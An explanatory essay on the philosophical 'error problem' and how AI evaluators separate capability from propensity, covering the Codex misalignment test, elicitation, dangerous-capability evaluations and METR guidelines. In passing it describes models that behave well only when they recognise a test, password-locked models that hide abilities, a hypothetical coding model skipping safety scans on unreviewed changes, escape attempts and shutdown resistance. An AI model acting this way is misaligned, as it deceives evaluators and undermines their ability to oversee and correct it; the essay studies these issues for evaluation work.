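# Capability and propensity in AI evaluation as an answer to the error problem

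## What is the error problem, and how does it arise for a model's values?

The error problem is an objection to the idea that what a person or machine means, or values, consists only in what it would do. Any such system would sometimes make mistakes. If everything it would do helps to fix what it means or values, its mistakes do too, so they no longer count as mistakes. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, gave the objection its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the meaning of words. People who test AI models meet a version of it whenever they try to infer what a model values from its behaviour. Their working answer is to separate what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity).

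Suppose a coding model is instructed to run a safety check, such as a scan for leaked passwords, before it submits any change to the code. Over 100 tasks, it runs the check 90 times and skips it 10 times. The 10 omissions may be slips, or the model may give the check no weight in tasks like those. An engineer who wants to fix the model needs to know which, because a reminder in the instructions may be enough to prevent slips, while a model that gives the check no weight may need different training.

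The word "slip" can refer to more than one kind of error. *Basics* (2022), a University of Pittsburgh Press text on error, separates cognitive error (a false belief), practical error (a failure to achieve what one set out to do) and evaluative error (a mistake about what matters). According to the text, the first makes us question an agent's intellect, the second its competence, and the third its judgment, "if not character". The log shows the same ten missing scans whether the coding model wrongly concluded that the change was exempt, set out to run the scan and lost track of it in a long task, or counted the scan as unimportant.

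A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. The example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* is a fragile glass, which would shatter if a rock struck it, even if no rock ever does. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, state the usual definition, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis:

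*S is disposed to yield m in response to s if and only if, were S to receive s, it would yield m.*

Language models normally pick their outputs partly at random, so many of their dispositions are probabilistic. The 10 omissions in 100 tasks therefore fit at least two sets of dispositions. The model may have a 10% chance of omitting the check on every task, or it may always omit the check on ten particular tasks and never on the others. Running each task 50 times would show which, but not whether the omissions were slips, because a system can be consistently careless about one kind of task and can act inconsistently on something it hardly values.

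On the dispositional view, a system's values are its dispositions. To value the safety check is to be disposed to run it when a task calls for it, and no further fact behind the behaviour could make that description true or false. Semantic dispositionalism is an older, related view in the philosophy of language. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) defines it as the view that speakers' dispositions make an expression refer to what it does. Guardo explains that part of its appeal is that it covers cases nobody has met. Past use of a colour word cannot settle whether the word applies to a shade the speaker has never seen, but the speaker may already have a disposition to apply it or withhold it. This feature also appeals to people who test models, because the situations that worry them most are often ones they have not been able to try. The dispositional view of values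 also lets them talk about a model's values without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### Plus, quus and the forgotten carry

Kripke asks the reader to imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer was 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

*x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.*

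Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quaddition. Kripke calls the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild", but he insists that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no fact about the person determines that they mean addition rather than quaddition by "+". The second is that if no fact determines this, then it is not true that they mean addition rather than quaddition.

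Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that the sceptic can raise the same doubt about a sum the person has done many times as about a new one, since someone could always have answered 125 to 68 + 57 without having meant addition. Similarly, an evaluator who ran the same tasks another hundred times would know more precisely how often the coding model omits the check, but still wouldn't know what the omissions are evidence of.

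Most people answer the sceptic by appealing to dispositions. If anyone had asked me for 68 + 57, I would have said 125, so I meant plus. Kripke turns this reply into a definition, which Jackman quotes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*: to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give the quus answer. This definition handles the original quus case, but it fails to account for mistakes.

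The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly fails to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds the nines, writes down 8, forgets the ten, adds the ones and arrives at 28. We would naturally say that she means addition and has made a mistake. On the dispositional definition, however, she has made no mistake, because her dispositions match a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function for 19 and 19.

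Handfield and Bird show that the dispositional account, combined with the simple conditional analysis, rules out error. Suppose someone answers 456 when asked for 189 + 277, which is 466. The analysis implies that the person had a disposition to give 456 and no disposition to give 466. The dispositional account then implies that the person meant some function whose value at that point is 456, not plus, so the answer was not an error. The same reasoning applies to anyone's wrong answer.

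Another of Kripke's objections is the finitude problem. Human brains and lives are limited, so some numbers are too long for anyone to add. A person's dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that differs from it only for those numbers. A model has comparable limits, if only because it can take in a limited amount of text at a time.

The error problem itself comes to this:

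1. A system's dispositions, and nothing else, fix what it means.
2. Some of those dispositions are dispositions to make mistakes: in certain circumstances the system would respond in a way that does not accord with what it means.
3. By step 1, these dispositions help to fix what the system means as much as any others do, so its responses in those circumstances do accord with what it means.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.
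5. Anyone who accepts that systems can be disposed to make mistakes must therefore give up step 1. Dispositions cannot by themselves fix what a system means.

A dispositionalist could keep step 1, deny step 2 and accept that Smith has never made a mistake. This is hard to accept because, as Boghossian (1989) explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, an expression with a meaning has conditions of correct use, and a disposition to use it in some way implies at most that one will use it that way, not that one should. The more common response is to amend step 1 so that only some dispositions count. Guardo's general formula for the dispositional view allows for this by referring to a speaker's dispositions "in conditions γ" without specifying γ. Here these are called standard conditions, the circumstances in which a disposition shows meaning or value rather than interference.

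### From sums to values

Kripke's argument is about words, but it is hard to confine to them. Boghossian points out that philosophers disagree over whether language gets its content from thought or thought from language, and that on either view a successful argument against meaning must also apply to thoughts and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly extends the argument to desires. If someone wants to smoke a particular brand of cigar, only smoking that brand satisfies the desire, just as 125 accords with meaning plus and 5 does not.

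A value here is what a system aims at or cares about, in any sense that allows its behaviour to serve or fail to serve that aim or concern. A model can have values of this kind without having feelings, or even beliefs in any rich sense. But because its behaviour can fail to serve a value, error is possible, and the five steps still hold with "values" in place of "means".

The dispositional view gives an odd result for the coding model. Suppose the model omits the check on ten kinds of task and runs it on all the others. On this view, its value is "run the check, except on tasks of those ten kinds", and by that standard it did the right thing 100 times out of 100. An evaluator who holds the view can never discover that a model cares about the check and sometimes forgets it, because the description of what the model cares about already includes the omissions as exceptions. But an evaluator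 who drops the view and is already confident that the model values the check can treat every omission as a mistake, and then no number of omissions would count against that confidence.

The comparison with arithmetic is loose in two places, and both affect what evaluators can hope to show. The first is that a sum has an agreed right answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct: it is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone means by "plus", and it is also the answer that fits what the speaker means. In Smith's case, everybody can see at once that 28 is not the sum, which is why they suspect a mistake. Values have no table of right answers. The nearest thing is the developer's instruction, which is a different sort of standard. *Human Error*, a work on human performance, defines error as deviation from "some intended, desired or ideal standard".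 The three usually coincide in a school sum, but they may not in the coding case. The omissions plainly depart from what the developer desired, and the evaluator wants to find out whether they also depart from anything the model was aiming at.

The other difference is that exceptions to a safety check are ordinary, whereas quus is a ridiculous thing to mean. Many human programmers would defend the policy "Run the scan unless the change only touches comments". A value may have exceptions or give way to other values such as speed, so behavior that looks like a failure to follow one value may faithfully follow another. Hardly anyone seriously believes that another person means quus, and the philosophical difficulty is to say what makes that belief false. Evaluators don't start with a similar agreement about the coding model, which may well value "the check, with exceptions".

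### Competence, performance and interference

The classic reply to the problem of mistakes comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language on particular occasions. Fluent speakers lose track of long sentences and say the wrong word when they are tired. A linguist describing the grammar of English leaves these mistakes out because they come from limits of memory and attention, not from the speaker's knowledge of English.

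The distinction seems to describe Smith correctly, since he has the competence to add but fails in performance. It also seems to help with the coding model, because we would say that the model values the check and that something interfered in ten tasks.

The problem is the phrase "got in the way". Smith's missing carry is a failure that needs explaining only if she is adding, and not if she is computing the function without carrying. So whoever calls the missing carry interference has already assumed an answer to the question of which function she means. Kripke himself grants that "computational error, finiteness of my capacity, and other disturbing factors" can keep people from answering as they should. But a dispositionalist has to identify those factors without using the notion of meaning. Otherwise, as Guardo stresses in the earlier paper, an account meant to explain meaning in other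 terms would be circular.

Handfield and Bird offer two cases that test how far an independent account of interference can go. In the first, a loud noise distracts a person in the middle of a sum and causes them to make a mistake in carrying. An observer can recognise the noise as a disturbance without knowing whether the person means addition or some stranger function, and can check the diagnosis by having the person repeat the sum in a quiet room. In the second, Saul has to add 187 and 23. He has silence, pencils, paper and coffee, but he forgets to carry. The same check isn't available, because his room is already quiet. If his lapse is interference, the interfering factor is something about Saul, and so are the dispositions that supposedly make him an adder. Anyone who calls the lapse interference therefore has to explain why his tendency to forget counts as interference and his tendency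 to carry counts as one of those dispositions.

Writing a general rule for this is difficult. Båve's *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* lists ineptitude, inattention, intoxication, confusion, fatigue and neural malfunction among the states that can stop a disposition from showing itself, and describes a dilemma. A definition that names every exception may never end, but one that says "in normal circumstances" is hard to spell out without making the account false or trivial. A trivial account of the coding model would say that it would run the check if nothing prevented it from doing what it cares about, which is true of any model, including one that doesn't care about the check. Båve nonetheless thinks the problem can be solved for a well-chosen set of very simple dispositions. Coates, in *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*, defends a more sophisticated dispositional account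 against Kripke's objection, as others have done since. Any version of the reply from competence needs a way to identify obstacles that doesn't start from what the system values.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Evaluators of AI models use terms that seem suited to the error problem. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, even if it doesn't do it by default. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a specified range of situations. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training to get the best performance a model is capable of. The coding model's rate of 90 checks in 100 tasks measures its propensity, but only for tasks and instructions like the ones in the test. To find out whether the model is capable of running the check in the other ten tasks, testers might add a reminder, supply a more reliable scanner, sample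 many attempts at each task, or train the model on worked examples.

These concepts seem to offer an account of interference that doesn't mention values. Suppose that the scanner crashed in three of the ten tasks, and that the model runs the check as soon as testers supply a working scanner. Like the loud noise, the crash is something anyone can identify, and the omission disappears when the obstacle does. In three more tasks, nothing the testers try gets the model to run the scan, because it cannot work out where the relevant files are. It lacks the capability, much as people are unable to add numbers that would take more than a lifetime to read. An evaluator can set these six omissions aside without assuming anything about what the model cares about. In the last four tasks, a one-line reminder is enough to get the model to run the check. The model was able to run it but by default did not,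 so these omissions stay in the record of its propensities and seem to count as evidence about its values. These four are the difficult cases, because Saul was also able to carry when he failed to do so.

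## How do evaluators separate what a model can do from what it tends to do?

Evaluators who set aside six of the coding model's omissions and keep the other four are applying a rule that OpenAI researchers set out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports how well Codex, a language model trained on code that programmers had shared publicly on GitHub, wrote short Python programs. In an appendix, the researchers ask whether Codex's bad code was the best it could do.

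### The Codex test

Informally, Chen and colleagues call a system misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. A system that lacks the ability is "just incompetent". The quotation marks around "capable" and "chooses" are theirs. Researchers at the time often said that a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants, but it was unclear whether a program that predicts text intends anything. The appendix therefore replaces intention with three conditions that an experimenter could in principle check. A model is misaligned with a user's intent if:

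1. it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A;
2. it is capable of outputting A instead;
3. it is capable of telling the situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

Under condition 2, a failure counts as misalignment only if the model could have done the task correctly. One prompt asked Codex for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers. Codex left w unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of the model, and found that Codex generally did worse as instructions grew longer. On one set of artificial problems, its pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra step. If nothing could have got Codex to write the function correctly, the bad code doesn't meet condition 2 and isn't evidence of misalignment.

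Under condition 3, a model is excused if it cannot tell what its developer wants. Suppose the developer of the coding model wants it to scan changes to settings files as well as changes to code. The model is able to run these scans, but nothing in its instructions or training would let it work out that the developer wants them.

Neither condition makes an exception for lapses. Saul forgot to carry, but he could have given the right sum and knew that the questioner wanted it, so his slip would count as misalignment under this test. The test doesn't distinguish between a system that fails to use an ability on one occasion and a system that declines to use it. Chen and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties", and this seems to be one of them.

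The word "capable" also needs a definition. For Chen and colleagues it includes latent abilities, which a model has but does not ordinarily show. They give two conditions, either of which is enough to establish that a model is capable of a task X:

- Someone can get the model to do X by rewriting the prompt, by fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used, by altering the network directly, or by some other technique that draws on abilities already there.
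- The model can do some other task Y, and it needs to do X in order to do Y.

A model that meets either condition has the ability, but one that meets neither may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. Excusing an error as incapacity requires evidence that the model could not have done better, and the definition specifies only what would show that it could.

As an answer to the error problem, the test has the advantage that an evaluator can state everything it requires of the model as a disposition: what the model outputs now, what it would output after a different prompt or a little more training, and how it would respond if the user wanted something else. The test needs no list of exceptions of the kind Båve discusses, because the evaluator compares the model's behaviour in different circumstances. But the standard of correctness comes from the user, so the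 test does not establish what the model is aiming at, if it is aiming at anything.

### The buggy-prompt experiment

Chen and colleagues applied the test to HumanEval, their own set of hand-written Python problems, each with a short description and automatic checks on the answer. For each of 30 problems in the set, they wrote a solution with one subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a mistyped character. Such code runs, often without an error message, but gives the wrong answer.

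They then had Codex models of several sizes solve 158 problems under different prompts. One version put three solved examples with correct code before the new problem, another used examples containing the subtle bugs, and a third had no examples. They also tried adding a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The problem under test never appeared among its own examples.

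Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

Whether these results show that the models are "misaligned" depends on how the researchers supported each condition. They had measured evidence for condition 2, because the models' success after correct examples showed that they could write better code than they wrote after buggy ones. For condition 3, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that someone could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. That is plausible for such a simple instruction. But the instruction's small effect is also what one would expect if the models had barely detected it, so a failure to detect it may explain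 part of the gap.

The experiment deals with lapses better than the definition alone because it compares rates. Codex presumably made some careless errors after correct examples too, and the comparison subtracts them, provided that buggy examples don't make lapses more common. Chen and colleagues consider a version of that worry, in which the buggy prompts were so unlike the training data that they left Codex unable to write good code, as the loud noise threw off the person doing a sum. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they designed the bugs to resemble common ones.

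The reply is reasonable, but it also suggests that Codex was doing what its training had prepared it to do. Chen and colleagues say that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt in the way its training data would than as "trying" to be helpful. If so, buggy code is a good continuation of buggy code, and it meets the only standard Codex was trained on even though it fails the user. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Codex valued bugs.

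The growth of the gap is the more informative result. If bad code after buggy prompts came from a general lack of skill, larger models should produce less of it. Chen and colleagues were looking for problems that would remain in more capable models, and they expected this one to persist or get worse with scale. The finding is poor evidence about how a current coding assistant handles a buggy file, because it concerns models from 2021 with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that were trained to predict code, not to carry out instructions. Its lasting contribution is the comparison between a model's best performance and its usual one.

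### Knowledge that a model cannot put into words

Beth Barnes, who worked on the Codex paper, tried to turn that comparison into a research programme. Her *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (Barnes, 2021) offered funding and advice to people who would measure misalignment in existing models. She thought it was difficult to measure a model's overall alignment, but fairly easy to find and count cases where a model obviously does worse than it could.

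Several of Barnes's proposed experiments concern what a model knows. One would repeat the Codex design with trivia questions, putting common misconceptions in the prompt instead of bugs and checking whether the model's accuracy falls. Another would test whether a simple predictor can pick out lines with bugs using the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of code. If it can, Barnes suggests, we should conclude that the model often "knows" that something is a bug, even when it writes one. She also proposed interviewing users about the main drawbacks of large models and estimating how many of them come from the model not using knowledge it has.

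Readers replied with questions and objections, and three of the exchanges bear on the coding model.

Suppose a model is poor at adding one-digit numbers but improves after a little fine-tuning on three-digit sums. A reply in the discussion under *Call for research on evaluating alignment* says that this would demonstrate misalignment in the original model, as long as the training was slight enough that it only revealed what the model already knew. The reply concedes that "slight enough" has no precise definition. The same difficulty arises with Smith, who forgets to carry. If she adds correctly after an hour with a tutor, the tutor may have reminded her to carry or taught her to.

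A second commenter pointed out that users want many things at once. A user who prefers working code to buggy code, other things being equal, may also want code that is short, clear or elegant. A model that falls short on one of these may be striking the balance the user would choose, or may be unable to do better on all of them at once. According to the reply, the definition does contain an unstated "all else being equal", but this probably wouldn't change many conclusions about the models of the time. It could easily change a conclusion about a safety check, though. If the coding model is also instructed to finish quickly, leaving out a slow scan may be a reasonable guess at what the developer would prefer.

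The third exchange concerned the claim that a model must be able to do X if it can do another task, Y, that requires X. A commenter objected that someone watching a model do Y can never be sure it did X along the way, since it may have used a different process whose result merely implies the answer to X. For instance, a model might reliably choose secure code by recognising whole patterns, without ever working out whether any single line is safe.

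The reply grants that evaluators need some assumptions about what happens inside the model, then describes a harder case. A model might know X well enough to use it in its plans even though no prompt or fine-tuning can get it to output X. The part of the system that works out X would be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers. People also have knowledge that they act on but cannot report or train themselves to report.

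If such models exist, the test will sometimes excuse the wrong failures. For example, the coding model might skip the scan mainly on changes that no human will review, yet be unable to say which changes those are, however it is questioned. An evaluator who relies on its answers would conclude that it cannot tell reviewed changes from unreviewed ones, and so that its omissions cannot depend on the difference. The evaluator would discover the mistake only by checking the log for that pattern. Nobody in the discussion produced a model like this. But to excuse a failure as ignorance, an evaluator has to establish that the model does not know the relevant fact, and a model that cannot output a fact may still know it.

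### How the pair became standard

Two years later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) applied the distinction to catastrophic risk. The 21 researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, wanted evaluators to find out how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and how far it has the propensity to do so. They called tests of capability "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests of propensity "alignment evaluations".

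The terms resemble those of the Codex paper, but capability has a different role. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model could do something good that it had failed to do, so evidence of capability counted against the model, because inability no longer explained the failure. Shevlane and colleagues ask whether a model could do something terrible, such as carry out a cyberattack or help to build a weapon. The capability is itself the hazard, and a low propensity to use it is reassuring. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A developer who wants to release such a model needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

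Shevlane and colleagues expected evidence of propensity to be harder to get than evidence of capability. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim about what it tends to do has to hold across a wide range of situations. For instance, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing many settings, concentrating on those most likely to reveal a problem, and studying how behaviour in one setting carries over to another. Their suggestions include honeypots, which are planted opportunities to misbehave.

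They also describe how each kind of test can mislead. An evaluator can underestimate what a model is able to do, because it may have abilities that nobody has found. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. An evaluator can also mistake a model's behaviour under observation for its general tendency, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately behave well during it.

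This scheme leaves out almost all mistakes. Shevlane and colleagues exclude the risk that a model performs an important task incompetently, because they consider existing tests of accuracy and robustness better suited to it. This is a sensible way to divide up work, but to apply it to the coding model, evaluators must already know why the model omits the scan. Carelessness would be a matter for accuracy tests, while giving the scan no weight would be a matter for alignment evaluations.

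European policymakers adopted the same vocabulary in 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out measures developers can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary but says its safety and security chapter may indicate the norms that will shape practice elsewhere. According to the European Commission, that chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

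A company that signs the code has to reassess its safety framework if one of its models has developed, or is likely to develop, "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". Under another measure, in the text published in *AI Act Documents*, the company has to update the report it files on each model if a change to the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. The examples given are further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do. This category is useful for the coding model because a scanner crash changes the model's surroundings without changing its skill or inclinations.

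The code's list of propensities covers more than alignment. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability" as examples. A model that is merely unreliable therefore has a propensity in the code's sense, whether or not it values anything. This is sensible for a regulator, because a careless error in a bridge design is dangerous whatever the designer cared about. But a finding about propensity in this sense does not by itself show whether a failure was a slip.

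Elicitation has become part of the standard as well. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, uses it to evaluate models "at the upper limit of their abilities", according to its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The EU code has an appendix on elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Developers who sign the code must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model.

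Those two benchmarks can lead to different conclusions about what a model can do. A well-funded attacker might fine-tune the model for weeks, whereas an ordinary customer types a request. The Future of Life Institute compares what eight developers disclosed about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The methods it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cybersecurity tests, and scoring that counts a model as successful if any of five attempts succeeds. Both methods raise the highest performance measured, but they don't show how often the model would reach it in ordinary use.

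### The procedure step by step

For a failure like a missing scan, the practice that these works describe comes down to four steps.

1. Observe the failure. The evaluator records what the model did, together with the instructions, tools and settings, and runs the task enough times to estimate how often the failure occurs.
2. Elicit. The evaluator repairs anything in the test that was broken and then uses elicitation to try to get the wanted behaviour.
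3. Retest. The evaluator gives the model the same tasks again and notes which failures disappear and what made them disappear. A separate test checks whether the model can tell when the developer wants the behaviour.
4. Classify. Failures that came from a broken test are spurious. Failures that survive every attempt at elicitation count as incapacity, and failures where the model could not tell what the developer wanted count as ignorance. The rest go down as propensity.

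Elicitation can supply knowledge as well as bring out ability. The one-line reminder in the retest showed that the coding model could run the scan in the last four tasks, but not that it knew, without the reminder, that these changes required one. To find that out, testers could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the standing instruction covers each of the four changes. Suppose it correctly answers yes for three and wrongly answers no for the fourth, a change to a settings file. The fourth omission then looks like ignorance, which doesn't seem to explain the other three.

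The evaluator also has to decide how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and got credit if any passed. Chen and colleagues show one problem that Codex had a 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. With 100 independent attempts, it would have about a 39% chance of solving it at least once. Whether Codex "can" solve the problem, and so whether its failures count as a lack of capability, depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

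If the evaluator settles on a threshold, ability and tendency combine in four ways:

| | Does it by default | Does not do it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Can do it | The coding model runs the scan when a task calls for it. | The model would run the scan after a reminder, but leaves it out. |
| Cannot do it reliably | The model starts the scan every time, but usually fails to complete it. | The model never runs the scan, and no prompt, tool or training gets it to. |

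Evaluators treat the failures in the top right cell as evidence about propensity. The failures in the bottom right cell don't provide this evidence, because a model that cannot run the scan would leave it out whether or not it was inclined to prioritize security. Similarly, a model that has never attacked a computer network has not shown restraint if it lacks the ability to attack one.

In the bottom left cell, "does" has to include trying, because a model cannot succeed at something it is unable to do. A model that keeps starting a scan it cannot finish has shown the inclination without the ability, and so has a model that tries to break out of its test environment and fails. An evaluator who records only successes would put both in the bottom right cell and miss the inclination, which is the most useful thing to know about them. To record them correctly, the evaluator must be able to recognise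 a failed attempt.

The procedure classifies the three remaining omissions in the coding model's record by elimination. The scanner worked, the model could use it, and the model knew that the instruction applied. None of the four steps checks for positive evidence that the model gave the scan little weight. Saul's missing carry would also remain after the same process of elimination.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer who needs a forecast of how often the model will skip the scan can use the measured rate, as long as the test resembles the model's actual work, and need not settle what the omissions express. Anyone who goes on to conclude that the omissions show what the model values is making six assumptions:

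1. Elicitation reveals an ability that the model already had and does not give it a new one.
2. Evaluators can recognise an attempt, including an attempt that fails.
3. The model's behaviour is enough to settle which failures are errors and which express its values.
4. The conditions of the test are the ones in which behaviour shows what the model values.
5. Evaluators can measure a tendency apart from the abilities that it draws on.
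6. Any failure that comes from neither inability nor ignorance expresses a value.

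## When does failure after elicitation show that a model cannot do a task?

The evaluator excused three of the coding model's omissions because nothing the testers tried got it to run the scan. Whether that excuse is justified depends on what they tried. With another prompt or a better search tool, the model might have found the files, and those omissions would then belong with the ones that a reminder fixed. Testers can also make the opposite mistake. If they train a model until it runs the scan, they may have given it a skill it lacked when it left the scan out, and it would make no sense to hold the earlier omissions against it.

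### What each kind of elicitation removes

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest kind of elicitation. It removes misunderstandings about the task and habits that the original wording triggered. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could evidently do better, since they gave other users better answers. Worked examples help when an instruction is hard to put into words. Two or three finished scan reports would show the coding model what a complete scan looks like, including details nobody thought to write down.

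Tools and scaffolding remove obstacles outside the model. Scaffolding is the software around a model that carries out its commands, returns the results and keeps its notes. A model that can only write text cannot run a scanner, even if it writes the right command. In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, says a model should at least have room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for it to take in at once.

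Repeated sampling reduces failures caused by bad luck, which helps explain why Codex solved far more problems in 100 attempts than in one. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI developers, favours counting a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds, when an attacker could also make many attempts. This is the case in coding, where an attacker can generate a hundred versions of a program and keep the one that works. The same model is less useful to someone who gets only one try.

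Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can remove habits that no prompt can change, such as doing half a job and suggesting that someone else finish it. Developers also keep "helpful-only" variants, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. A chat model's refusal to write an attack program is not evidence of whether it could write one, and testing the helpful-only variant avoids the refusal.

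Performance also depends on time and on the user's expertise, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete until the evaluator specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of training.

### One success and many failures

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would get it to do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French-English dictionary. This definition is narrower than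 the Codex paper's, which also counts abilities that a little fine-tuning brings out.

On either definition, one prompt that works shows that the model has the ability, but nobody can try every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't. Successes need checking too. METR warns that a model may have memorised a solution or solved a hard task by a lucky guess, and that a bug in the scoring may pass a wrong answer. But an evaluator can look for each of these problems, and repeating the task with different details removes most of the doubt.

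How much a failure shows depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the ability is there. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the coding model can find the files in the three tasks. If the testers' methods bring out an ability of this kind 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 9%. If the methods work only half the time, a failed search lowers it to about 33%, even though the logs could be identical.

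For most abilities, nobody knows how often elicitation methods work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there will always be some way left to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" to how much elicitation evaluators should do. METR asks evaluators to sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR concedes in a footnote that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. The declaration is therefore about known methods, and doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

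### Tests that demand too much

A model may also fail because the test requires more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Developmental psychologists have long faced this problem when testing children. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra requirements task demands and looked for their effects in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

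They tested four abilities, each with a more demanding test and a less demanding one. For two kinds of reasoning, the more demanding test had the model write out its answer, while the less demanding test compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed set of answers. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A hasty reader will say that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. For word prediction and grammar, the more demanding test asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical. The less demanding test left out the question and measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

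The models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank also followed a single model through ten stages of training and found that the gap shrank as training went on. But in the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with size on three of the four abilities, and for problems like the one about the coat, the overall relationship between size and the gap was not statistically significant.

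This is an old result about models that had received no fine-tuning, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about a current assistant, but the lesson about failure applies more widely. METR describes a version of it for agents, which are models that act through tools. A task may be harder for the agent than for the people who tried it first, because a website blocks anything that behaves like a bot.

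Which demands count as additional depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Having to interpret an instruction is an obstacle in a test of whether a model has picked up English grammar, but part of the job in a test of whether it could work as a copy editor. An easier test can also be too generous. On the problems with a tempting wrong answer, Hu and Frank found that the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but had a much stronger preference for strange answers that were neither. A test that compares only the correct and tempting answers would count this as a success.

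### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR's guidelines turn the search for obstacles into a procedure. The evaluators begin with a development set, a group of practice tasks on which they diagnose failures and try to fix them, and then run the model on a separate test set. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes contrasts this kind of protocol with a benchmark, which is usually just a set of data. The guidelines sort failures into three types:

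- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work for nearly any other task as well. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked when it has plenty of its budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The agent reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept, struggles to use information from earlier in the task, or forgets its goal.
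- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to check less would help on this task and hurt on others.

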